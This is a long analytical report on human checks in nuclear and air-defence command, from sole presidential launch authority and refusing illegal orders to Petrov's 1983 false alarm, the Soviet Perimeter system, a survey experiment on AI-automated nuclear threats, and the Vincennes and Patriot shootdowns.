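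Neither man had the legal power to block an order. Schlesinger was in the chain of command for ordinary operations, but a nuclear order did not need his agreement. Milley, as chairman, was by law an adviser who commanded no forces. He told the Senate that September that he had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command and that his job was to be informed and give advice. If an order had come and either man had said no, a duty officer would have had to choose between the president's authenticated command and an objection with no legal force.

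No order came, so nobody knows which the officer would have chosen. Blair thought the 1974 intervention might have been prudent but called it unreliable and a bad precedent. He noted that both secretaries were civilians without military backgrounds, and he doubted that the former generals around Trump in 2018 would do anything similar. In 2021 a serving general took a fairly similar step, which suggests that such checks depend on who holds the post.

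### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to join a Minuteman crew. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had not refused an order, but he wanted to know what check existed on the president, since the system had so many at lower levels.

The Air Force removed Hering from training. He pressed the question through official channels, and a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether it is lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human being. His career ended in 1975, after more than twenty years of service.

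The decision made sense from the Air Force's point of view, since a crew that demands proof of the president's sanity can't launch in two minutes. But the Air Force never gave him a satisfactory answer, and other trainees could see what had happened to him after he asked.

### The duty to refuse, and the price of being wrong

American service members "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders", according to the Pentagon's manual on the law of war. Those who obey cannot use the order as a defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when his platoon murdered villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but a military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973.

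The word "clearly" favours obedience in most doubtful cases. Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* reports lawyers as saying that military law presumes a superior's order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A subordinate who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful has committed an offence. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command can bring five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. A subordinate who obeys a doubtful order that a court later finds unlawful has a fair chance of a defence. Someone who is 60% sure that an order is illegal therefore has strong personal reasons to carry it out.

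Launch crews have even less information. Whether a nuclear strike is lawful depends on facts such as whether an attack is under way, what the target contributes to the enemy's war effort and how many civilians would die. The crew's message contains none of these facts. The same plan might be lawful as a reply to an attack but unlawful otherwise, and the message would look the same in either case.

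Military lawyers have also vetted the target plans in advance, so a crew has some reason to presume that any plan on the list is legal. Blair doubts that the lawyers applied the law strictly, since the plans include more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them inside cities. Even a careful review could only approve a plan for assumed circumstances. Only the people in the emergency conference can compare those assumptions with what is actually happening.

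General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command until 2013, thought that senior officers would do this. In November 2017 he told the Senate hearing where Feaver testified that the military does not follow orders blindly. He said that if he had received an order he thought unlawful, he would have said he had a question and was not ready to proceed. A senator asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly. General John Hyten, who held the post at the time, said that week that he would tell the president if an order was illegal, and that they would then work out a lawful option.

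The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman object to relying on disobedience and would have civilian officials check legality instead. Blair criticises the generals' assurances on several grounds. The launch order goes from the Pentagon directly to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time, so an order to cancel it would almost certainly arrive too late. The generals spoke only of illegal orders, which leaves out orders that are lawful but terrible, and they gave little idea of what they would consider illegal. Military training and culture also favour obedience. If refusal did become a dependable safeguard, officers would in effect hold a veto over elected leaders.

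Kehler's assurance is most believable for an unprompted strike that takes days to prepare, because the head of Strategic Command would have many chances to raise questions. During an attack warning, he might have half a minute, and he would spend it on the briefing. Similarly, Lewis and Tertrais think that someone lower in the chain of command might resist an unexpected order, but that in a crisis even a completely irrational order might go through.

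### The "illegal orders" video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had all served in the military or intelligence released a video addressed to people still serving. They were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. They told service members "you can refuse illegal orders" and "you must refuse illegal orders", without naming a specific order. At the time, President Trump was sending National Guard troops into American cities, and US forces were striking boats that the administration said carried drugs. Press reports said that in one strike that September, a second attack killed survivors clinging to the wreckage.

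Two days later Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH" and demanded that the members stand trial. Goodlander, Crow and colleagues (2026) describe what followed in *Brief for Amici Curiae Representative Maggie Goodlander, Representative Jason Crow*. The FBI's counterterrorism division asked to interview all six members. Prosecutors contacted them but could not name the crime under investigation. On 10 February 2026 the Justice Department reportedly asked a grand jury to indict them, and the jurors refused, apparently unanimously.

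Kelly was the only one the Pentagon could discipline, because he is a retired Navy captain who still draws military retirement pay. It announced a review in November and raised the possibility of recalling him to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him, began proceedings that could lower his retired rank and pay, and warned him of possible prosecution if he continued. Kelly sued a week later. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while the case continues. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) held that Kelly was likely to win on free-speech grounds, because no court had extended the limits on serving members' speech to retired ones.

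The government's case rests on discipline. In his letter, Hegseth cites a pattern of public statements between June and December 2025, including the video. He concluded that Kelly had called lawful operations illegal and had counselled troops to refuse orders related to them. In its appeal brief, quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, the government argues that Kelly is still a member of the armed forces and could influence people on active duty. At the hearing, the paper reports, the government's lawyer said that when speech counsels disobedience, the balance must always favour the military, "whether you're active or you're retired". The worry about discipline has some merit, because a soldier who hears from a senator and former captain that illegal orders may be coming could well start to doubt lawful ones.

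Kelly's side replies that the video stated settled law. Rizzo reports that Kelly's lawyers also cited a 2016 speech in which Hegseth said the military would not follow unlawful orders from a commander-in-chief. The other five members argue that legislators on the armed services committees can't do their job if the executive can punish them for describing the law. Seventy-three former admirals, generals and service secretaries also backed Kelly, and Reason (2026) reports that they stressed the chilling effect on the country's roughly two million military retirees.

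The government accuses Kelly of counselling disobedience to lawful orders, but in the video he speaks of illegal ones. Asked about this at the appeal hearing on 7 May 2026, the Justice Department's lawyer agreed that the link between the video and the accusation was "the Secretary's inference", according to Law & Crime's *Fresh off 'illegal orders' beatdown, Hegseth targets 'Captain' Kelly* (2026). *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that two of the three judges seemed ready to rule for Kelly. One of them, Nina Pillard, said that the Naval Academy teaches every student the same principle about illegal orders. The third, Karen Henderson, seemed more sympathetic to the government. The court had not ruled by mid-November, when the Arizona Daily Star's *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* described the appeal as ongoing.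 That month the House shelved articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which accused him of retaliating against Kelly.

A final victory for Kelly would do little for an officer in Hering's position. Leon's reasoning depends on Kelly being retired, and it doesn't strengthen the weaker speech rights of people on active duty, who are the only ones able to refuse an order. Kelly also has a Senate seat, good lawyers and a national audience. A captain on a missile base who followed the case would have learned that repeating the official rule in public can bring a criminal investigation, and that a court may step in months later.

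### Proposals to share or slow the decision

Betts and Waxman propose requiring the defense secretary to confirm that an order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, before any first use of nuclear weapons. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because it would help protect against hackers who fake a president's order. He adds that the legal certification would be a formality unless lawyers set firm guidelines beforehand.

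The plan would slow down a rash president and make a coerced one less dangerous, since an attacker would have to control three people. It is weaker when the president applies the pressure, because the president can fire both officials. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the third official in line carried out the order the same evening. A president might likewise replace officials who refused a nuclear order until one complied, although two refusals in one night would at least alert the rest of the government.

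The harder problem is decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order a response. Suppose each of the two officials has an independent 90% chance of being reached in time. Both would then be available only 81% of the time, so nearly one in five proper orders would fail. Giving each a deputy who is just as easy to reach raises the figure to 98%, but a strike on Washington could kill all four. This risk explains why Betts and Waxman apply the rule only to first use and not to retaliation.

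Nobody can always tell a first strike from retaliation in time. If sensors wrongly report an attack and the president "retaliates", the United States has struck first while following the rules for retaliation. Second signatures and similar reforms, which are aimed at a reckless president, therefore do little when the president has been deceived.

A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu goes further and forbids first use unless Congress has declared war and specifically authorised a nuclear strike. The president could still respond to a confirmed nuclear attack, so the bill's protection against false alarms depends on what counts as confirmation. Of the proposals here, it sets the highest barrier to an unprompted strike, and hundreds of legislators are harder to coerce than two appointees. Blair objects that Congress might be too slow if, for instance, North Korea were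 about to launch, and that once Congress had given permission, the president would again decide alone, even if the crisis had changed completely. Lewis and Tertrais are sceptical because Congress already has the power to declare war and has consistently avoided using it.

Under one proposal, Congress would require the president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "time and circumstances permitting", without giving any of them a veto. The requirement couldn't block a proper order, but it would make it harder for a president to decide with only one general on the phone. The "time and circumstances" exception is much the same as the one in the 1962 promise to NATO, and a president who was in a hurry or wanted to avoid an argument could use it to skip the consultation.

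Defenders of sole authority have a serious case. Sole authority keeps the decision with an elected civilian rather than the generals, as Truman intended, and allows a response before an attack destroys the missiles or the people who command them. Each person with a veto is another person an enemy could kill, deceive or blackmail. Feaver describes the history of nuclear command as trial and error, in which fixes had unintended side effects, and warns against fixes that do more harm than the original problem. Blair, a critic of sole authority, agrees that civilian control must never give way.

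The argument that deterrence requires a single decision-maker is weaker. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel all lean towards collective decisions, and Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take these countries less seriously. Changing to collective decisions might still carry risks for the United States, because its land-based missiles are more vulnerable than Britain's submarines. But the finding suggests that the need for speed comes more from the weapons and the plans for using them than from deterrence in general.

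Blair's main proposal is to end launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming warheads land, and to scrap the silo-based missiles that make it tempting. Submarines can wait months for an order, so the president would no longer have to decide in six minutes on evidence that might be false. This is the only one of these reforms that would do much to reduce haste in a false alarm. It would not by itself restrain a president determined to strike first, so Blair pairs it with a policy of no first use and says that no single reform is enough.

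It also makes the risk of decapitation more important, because waiting is safe only if someone with the authority to decide survives the attack. Blair would move the president and successors quickly to protected command posts and fund communications before new weapons. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with the same danger by giving military commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the government rolled this back only when the Cold War ended.

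## Soviet officers and automated warning: the 1983 false alarm and the Perimeter system

Soviet planners, like American planners, feared both a false alarm and an attack that killed the leadership, but they divided the work between people and machines differently. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov is the best-known Soviet example of a person overruling a machine, though he could neither order nor veto a launch. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that processed data from the satellites watching American missile fields.

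The satellite system had been in official service for nine months. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer gave the detection its highest reliability rating, then registered four more launches and changed the warning to "missile strike". In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said that his job was to report a strike to his superiors and that the protocol was to rely on the computer's readouts. No rule limited how long he could think, but every second he took left the leadership with less time. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned.

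He had several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and an attack out of nowhere seemed unlikely even in a tense year. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and TIME reports that he had helped to design and install the command centre. Operators checking the visual picture from the satellites saw no missiles. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he distrusted even that because it seemed too clean. Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing, but this evidence probably came too late to explain his first report. The radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so real missiles would have appeared on radar only about 15 minutes after the first alert. The lack of radar detections more likely reassured him after his call, during a wait he put at 23 minutes. He was never certain, and he later called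 the odds 50-50.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana lined up that night, so high clouds could reflect sunlight that looked like the glare of rocket exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. All five detections had the same cause, so they were not independent evidence of an attack, and the many levels of checks all used the same misleading signal. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle.

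An official commission blamed the false alarm on the software's handling of difficult lighting. A few days after the alarm, Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook, and he kept silent about the incident for ten years. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

### Would his report have led to a launch?

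Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the computer's alarm went up the chain automatically and apparently reached the General Staff, the top military command. Petrov then told his superiors not to believe the warning they already had. Many retellings say instead that he kept the alarm to himself. The BBC article says so in its opening, but then describes his call to headquarters.

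The larger claim is that the Soviet Union would have launched if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Blair thought that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to respond, would have decided to retaliate. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks this extremely unlikely because of how the Soviet procedure worked. In peacetime the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. An alarm from Petrov's centre had to pass through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces before the General Staff could act on it. If the General Staff believed it, a duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

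If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They might hold back even after a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone, which would have made a reckless or coerced leader less dangerous than under the American system.

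This patience had a practical basis. The Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so satellites could confirm an attack but could not give its leaders much time. Planners therefore expected to lose most of their land-based missiles and still retaliate with the rest. One Soviet document assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 American targets.

Earlier false alarms support Podvig's reading. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, but nobody activated the launch procedure, and the early-warning army called off the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

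Podvig makes the stronger case, though he relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents are available. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he called it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he called it likely. He also grants that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning alone. The historian Sergey Radchenko, interviewed in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), finds the evidence for the episode somewhat unreliable, while Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

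Petrov's phone call was still hard to make, because he did not know what his superiors would do and he was contradicting a system whose designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. A Russian officer today might have more reason to worry, since the nuclear doctrines of 2020 and 2024 explicitly mention using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data on a launch. Podvig suspects, however, that the procedure has changed less than the wording.

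### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the submarine B-59 had none of these layers above it. American ships and aircraft were hunting it near Cuba. Its crew had custody of one nuclear torpedo, Soviet weapons did not yet have code locks, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave the account that made the incident famous. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says the submarine was submerged with its batteries almost flat. He describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C in most compartments, carbon dioxide near a deadly level and men fainting one after another. By his account, depth charges exploded beside the hull for about four hours, and Savitsky, exhausted and furious, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then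 consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a different account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington. In his telling, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

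The two versions differ on where the confrontation took place and whether the order got through, and Ketov was not aboard. In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have dived and taken the attack for war, but he did not describe his own role and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons. The brigade's commanders did not mention the incident in a report they drafted in December 1962, and the archive takes this as a sign that they meant to hide it. Radchenko calls the evidence "not particularly convincing". He had hoped that files declassified by Russia in 2022 would settle the matter, but they contained nothing about it. He accepts that this doesn't prove the incident never happened.

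At a 2002 conference on the crisis, the archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. In Orlov's version, the captain, Savitsky, consults two officers and then decides to surface. In Ketov's, Arkhipov talks him down. Arkhipov does not overrule the captain in either version. If either is roughly right, it mattered that Arkhipov did not have to defy a superior. Orlov gives him the same naval rank as Savitsky, and he held a senior post in the brigade. A junior officer who noticed the same signals might not have been able to call the captain back. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway, which nobody had designed as a safeguard, also gave Arkhipov time to do so.

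### How Perimeter works

The policy of waiting for explosions left the Soviet Union vulnerable to decapitation. In the later Cold War it therefore built a backup system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. Combining Podvig's account with that of Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it works roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leaders send the preliminary command. It also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions hold.
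2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks for contact with the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. If they still answer, the decision stays with them.
4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers order a launch, command missiles take off and transmit the order directly to the missile silos. This bypasses the intermediate headquarters, and with them anyone there who might have refused.

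It is not known how much freedom the officers in the bunker have. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a period of threat after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way, which means Perimeter kept a human in the loop.

The argument for Perimeter is that it removes the leaders' reason to hurry. A general secretary who hears of incoming missiles and fears he will be dead in ten minutes has to choose between launching on uncertain evidence and perhaps never launching at all. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, no explosions follow and nothing further happens. An American president who plans to launch on warning, by contrast, has only minutes to decide.

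Perimeter's launch conditions are not fully independent, because one explosion in Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. An accident or a terrorist attack could cause such an explosion during a crisis, after the leaders had already sent the preliminary command. If the leaders were still alive, they might treat a single explosion as an accident. The duty officers in the bunker would have to make the same judgment with less information and no superior to consult, probably believing that their families were dead. A kidnapper's threat could hardly put them under more pressure, and no second headquarters would check their decision.

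### Removing the human on purpose

Perimeter's designers wanted to guarantee retaliation. A state could also automate its weapons to make a threat to start a nuclear war more believable. If carrying out the threat would be suicidal, the adversary may expect the leader to back down at the last moment or an officer to refuse, so an officer's freedom to refuse weakens the threat. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

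Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether people respond this way. They asked participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order. The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of British citizens, who each read one version, and on 117 members of the British parliament, who each read both.

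| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

These effects are differences in percentage points, which can look quite different from relative changes. In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one, which is an increase of 9.1 percentage points, or 83% in relative terms. Those participants also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher under automation, while the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly between the two threats.

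In a simple model, a country backs down when the probability of a nuclear strike multiplied by the damage exceeds the loss from giving way. Automation is supposed to work by raising that probability. The MPs' answers don't fit this model, because their average estimate of the probability stayed the same, yet fewer of them would defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

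In an August 2026 commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first sample, but only the second finding holds for the MPs. The researchers also told all respondents that the system was definitely on, whereas a real leader would have to prove this to an enemy who suspects a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they worry that a government might find the bargaining advantage tempting.

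### Is human fallibility a protection?

The political scientist Nathan Orlando defends the hesitation that such a government would want to remove. In a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and that human doubt and fear help keep it stable. He thinks AI could help with intelligence and data analysis but should not decide on launches, partly because it performs poorly in unfamiliar situations.

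One of Orlando's examples is from October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland warned NORAD, with 99.9% certainty, of a Soviet missile attack. The radar signals had bounced off the rising moon, and the station corrected the error before NORAD told the president. His other main example is Petrov, but he uses the popular version, in which Petrov does nothing and his superiors would almost certainly have launched. Orlando concedes that rivals may automate anyway, and that an attacker who suspects automatic retaliation will be more cautious. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that automated launch decisions would bring no security benefit. A stronger argument would be that the benefit isn't worth the risk.

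A more basic objection is that people remember the cases in which human judgment happened to be right. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have a perfect record. Petrov's success cannot show that he would have recognised a real attack. In other military work, crews have misread good data, with fatal results.

Petrov's reasoning can still be judged apart from its outcome. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm is genuine only about 1% of the time, so an officer is right to doubt it even if the computer rates it as highly reliable. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm is genuine about 91% of the time. The figures are invented, but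 they show why an officer's doubt is most useful in calm periods, when most alarms are false. In a crisis like that of October 1962, doubt would be much harder to justify, but even more valuable if the alarm were false.

A less famous incident gives a better idea of how often people catch such errors, because it involved many officers at once. Podvig writes that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. The remaining centre put its division on alert, which was far short of a launch order. This was a good result for human judgment, but Perimeter would leave the decision to whoever was on duty in a single bunker. Petrov himself said that the Soviet Union was lucky to have him on shift, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey.

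## Air defence crews with seconds to decide: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Unlike Petrov, air defence crews control weapons themselves. They have minutes or seconds to decide, and people may die if they make the wrong choice, whether that is to fire or to hold fire. Two American systems provide well-documented cases. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and the Army's Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Neither was AI in today's sense. Their software tracked objects and applied fixed rules, and a crew approved each shot or could still stop it. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 Patriot crews accepted false data and shot down two friendly aircraft.

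### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, new orders allowed captains to fire without waiting for an enemy to shoot first. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reported that intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend and that Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

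On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, on a route that passed over the fight. Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony (distances are in nautical miles):

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What happened in the command centre |
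|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civilian code | Crew labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code | Identification supervisor reports a military code used by Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Captain's air adviser reports an F-14 to the task force commander |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
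| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent follow within a minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

All 290 people on board died.

Standing guidance applied the hostile label to every aircraft coming out of Iran. The F-14 report probably came from the way the identification equipment worked. Under a system called identification friend or foe, aircraft answer a radio query with a code. The airliner sent only its civilian code throughout the flight, but the supervisor was using a separate unit that kept querying the same patch of sky until he moved it by hand. He left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The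 supervisor had also checked a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

One officer jumped up and correctly warned Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also asked the task force commander to approve the shot. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to check the reports from the Vincennes, so his approval relied on Rogers's mistaken account.

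The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its operators read the aircraft's civilian code and judged that it was a pilgrim flight. They said they told their superior, who did not recall hearing this. The captain of the Sides thought the aircraft was no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The inquiry's timeline does not show that either judgment reached Rogers.

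Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of his two guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. He had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 380 knots, the airliner needed roughly 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles to 10, and the ship's defences became less effective inside 10 miles. The delay gave the crew time to correct the mistake, but they instead told him the aircraft was diving.

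### Scenario fulfilment and the case against the inquiry

The descent reports came mainly from a petty officer, who called them out at every break on the internal circuit and eventually shouted them. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. Rogers's air adviser had a readout in front of him but did not check it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that "data to me doesn't mean anything".

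Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects a certain event unconsciously interprets new information to fit that expectation. Once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he expected it to dive next. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak, so he took the lead himself, and others accepted his reports.

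This diagnosis is plausible, but the inquiry didn't establish it. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty left open the simpler explanation that the petty officer may have called out decreasing distances that listeners took for altitudes, or misread distance as altitude himself. The crew's memories were also unreliable. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea.

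The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. All three considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had been told.

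There are good reasons to treat their verdict with caution. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe then endorsed Fogarty's report, found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible. The defence secretary told Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure he had reported, according to a memo in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

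Crowe's case against Iran rested on the claim that Iran had started the gunfight. But ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) says the cruiser was in Iranian territorial waters while it was pursuing the gunboats, and Fogarty himself found that it entered them during the engagement. Two of the ship's radio warnings to the airliner said the ship was in international waters.

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, and the tapes support him. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military software cases, argues that performing as designed is too low a standard, because software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. The military usually set its requirements first and consulted operators near the end, when changing the design was too expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise argues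 that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in the field.

The tapes contain some evidence for this view. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times without success, because the air defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation steps. The coordinator, who was new to the post and had learned it on the job, kept pressing "engage" when the console required him to select a weapon. His difficulty delayed the launch only slightly, but it suggests he had little attention to spare for checking the altitude.

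### Patriot in Iraq

In 2003 Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Its main job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

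- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado did not answer the encrypted identification query, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used, although a complete power failure would presumably have prevented that reply too.
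- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two estimates may start from different points. Either way, a short delay would have helped, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

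*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders are bound to fail occasionally in a large air force, and a battery should be able to cope when one does.

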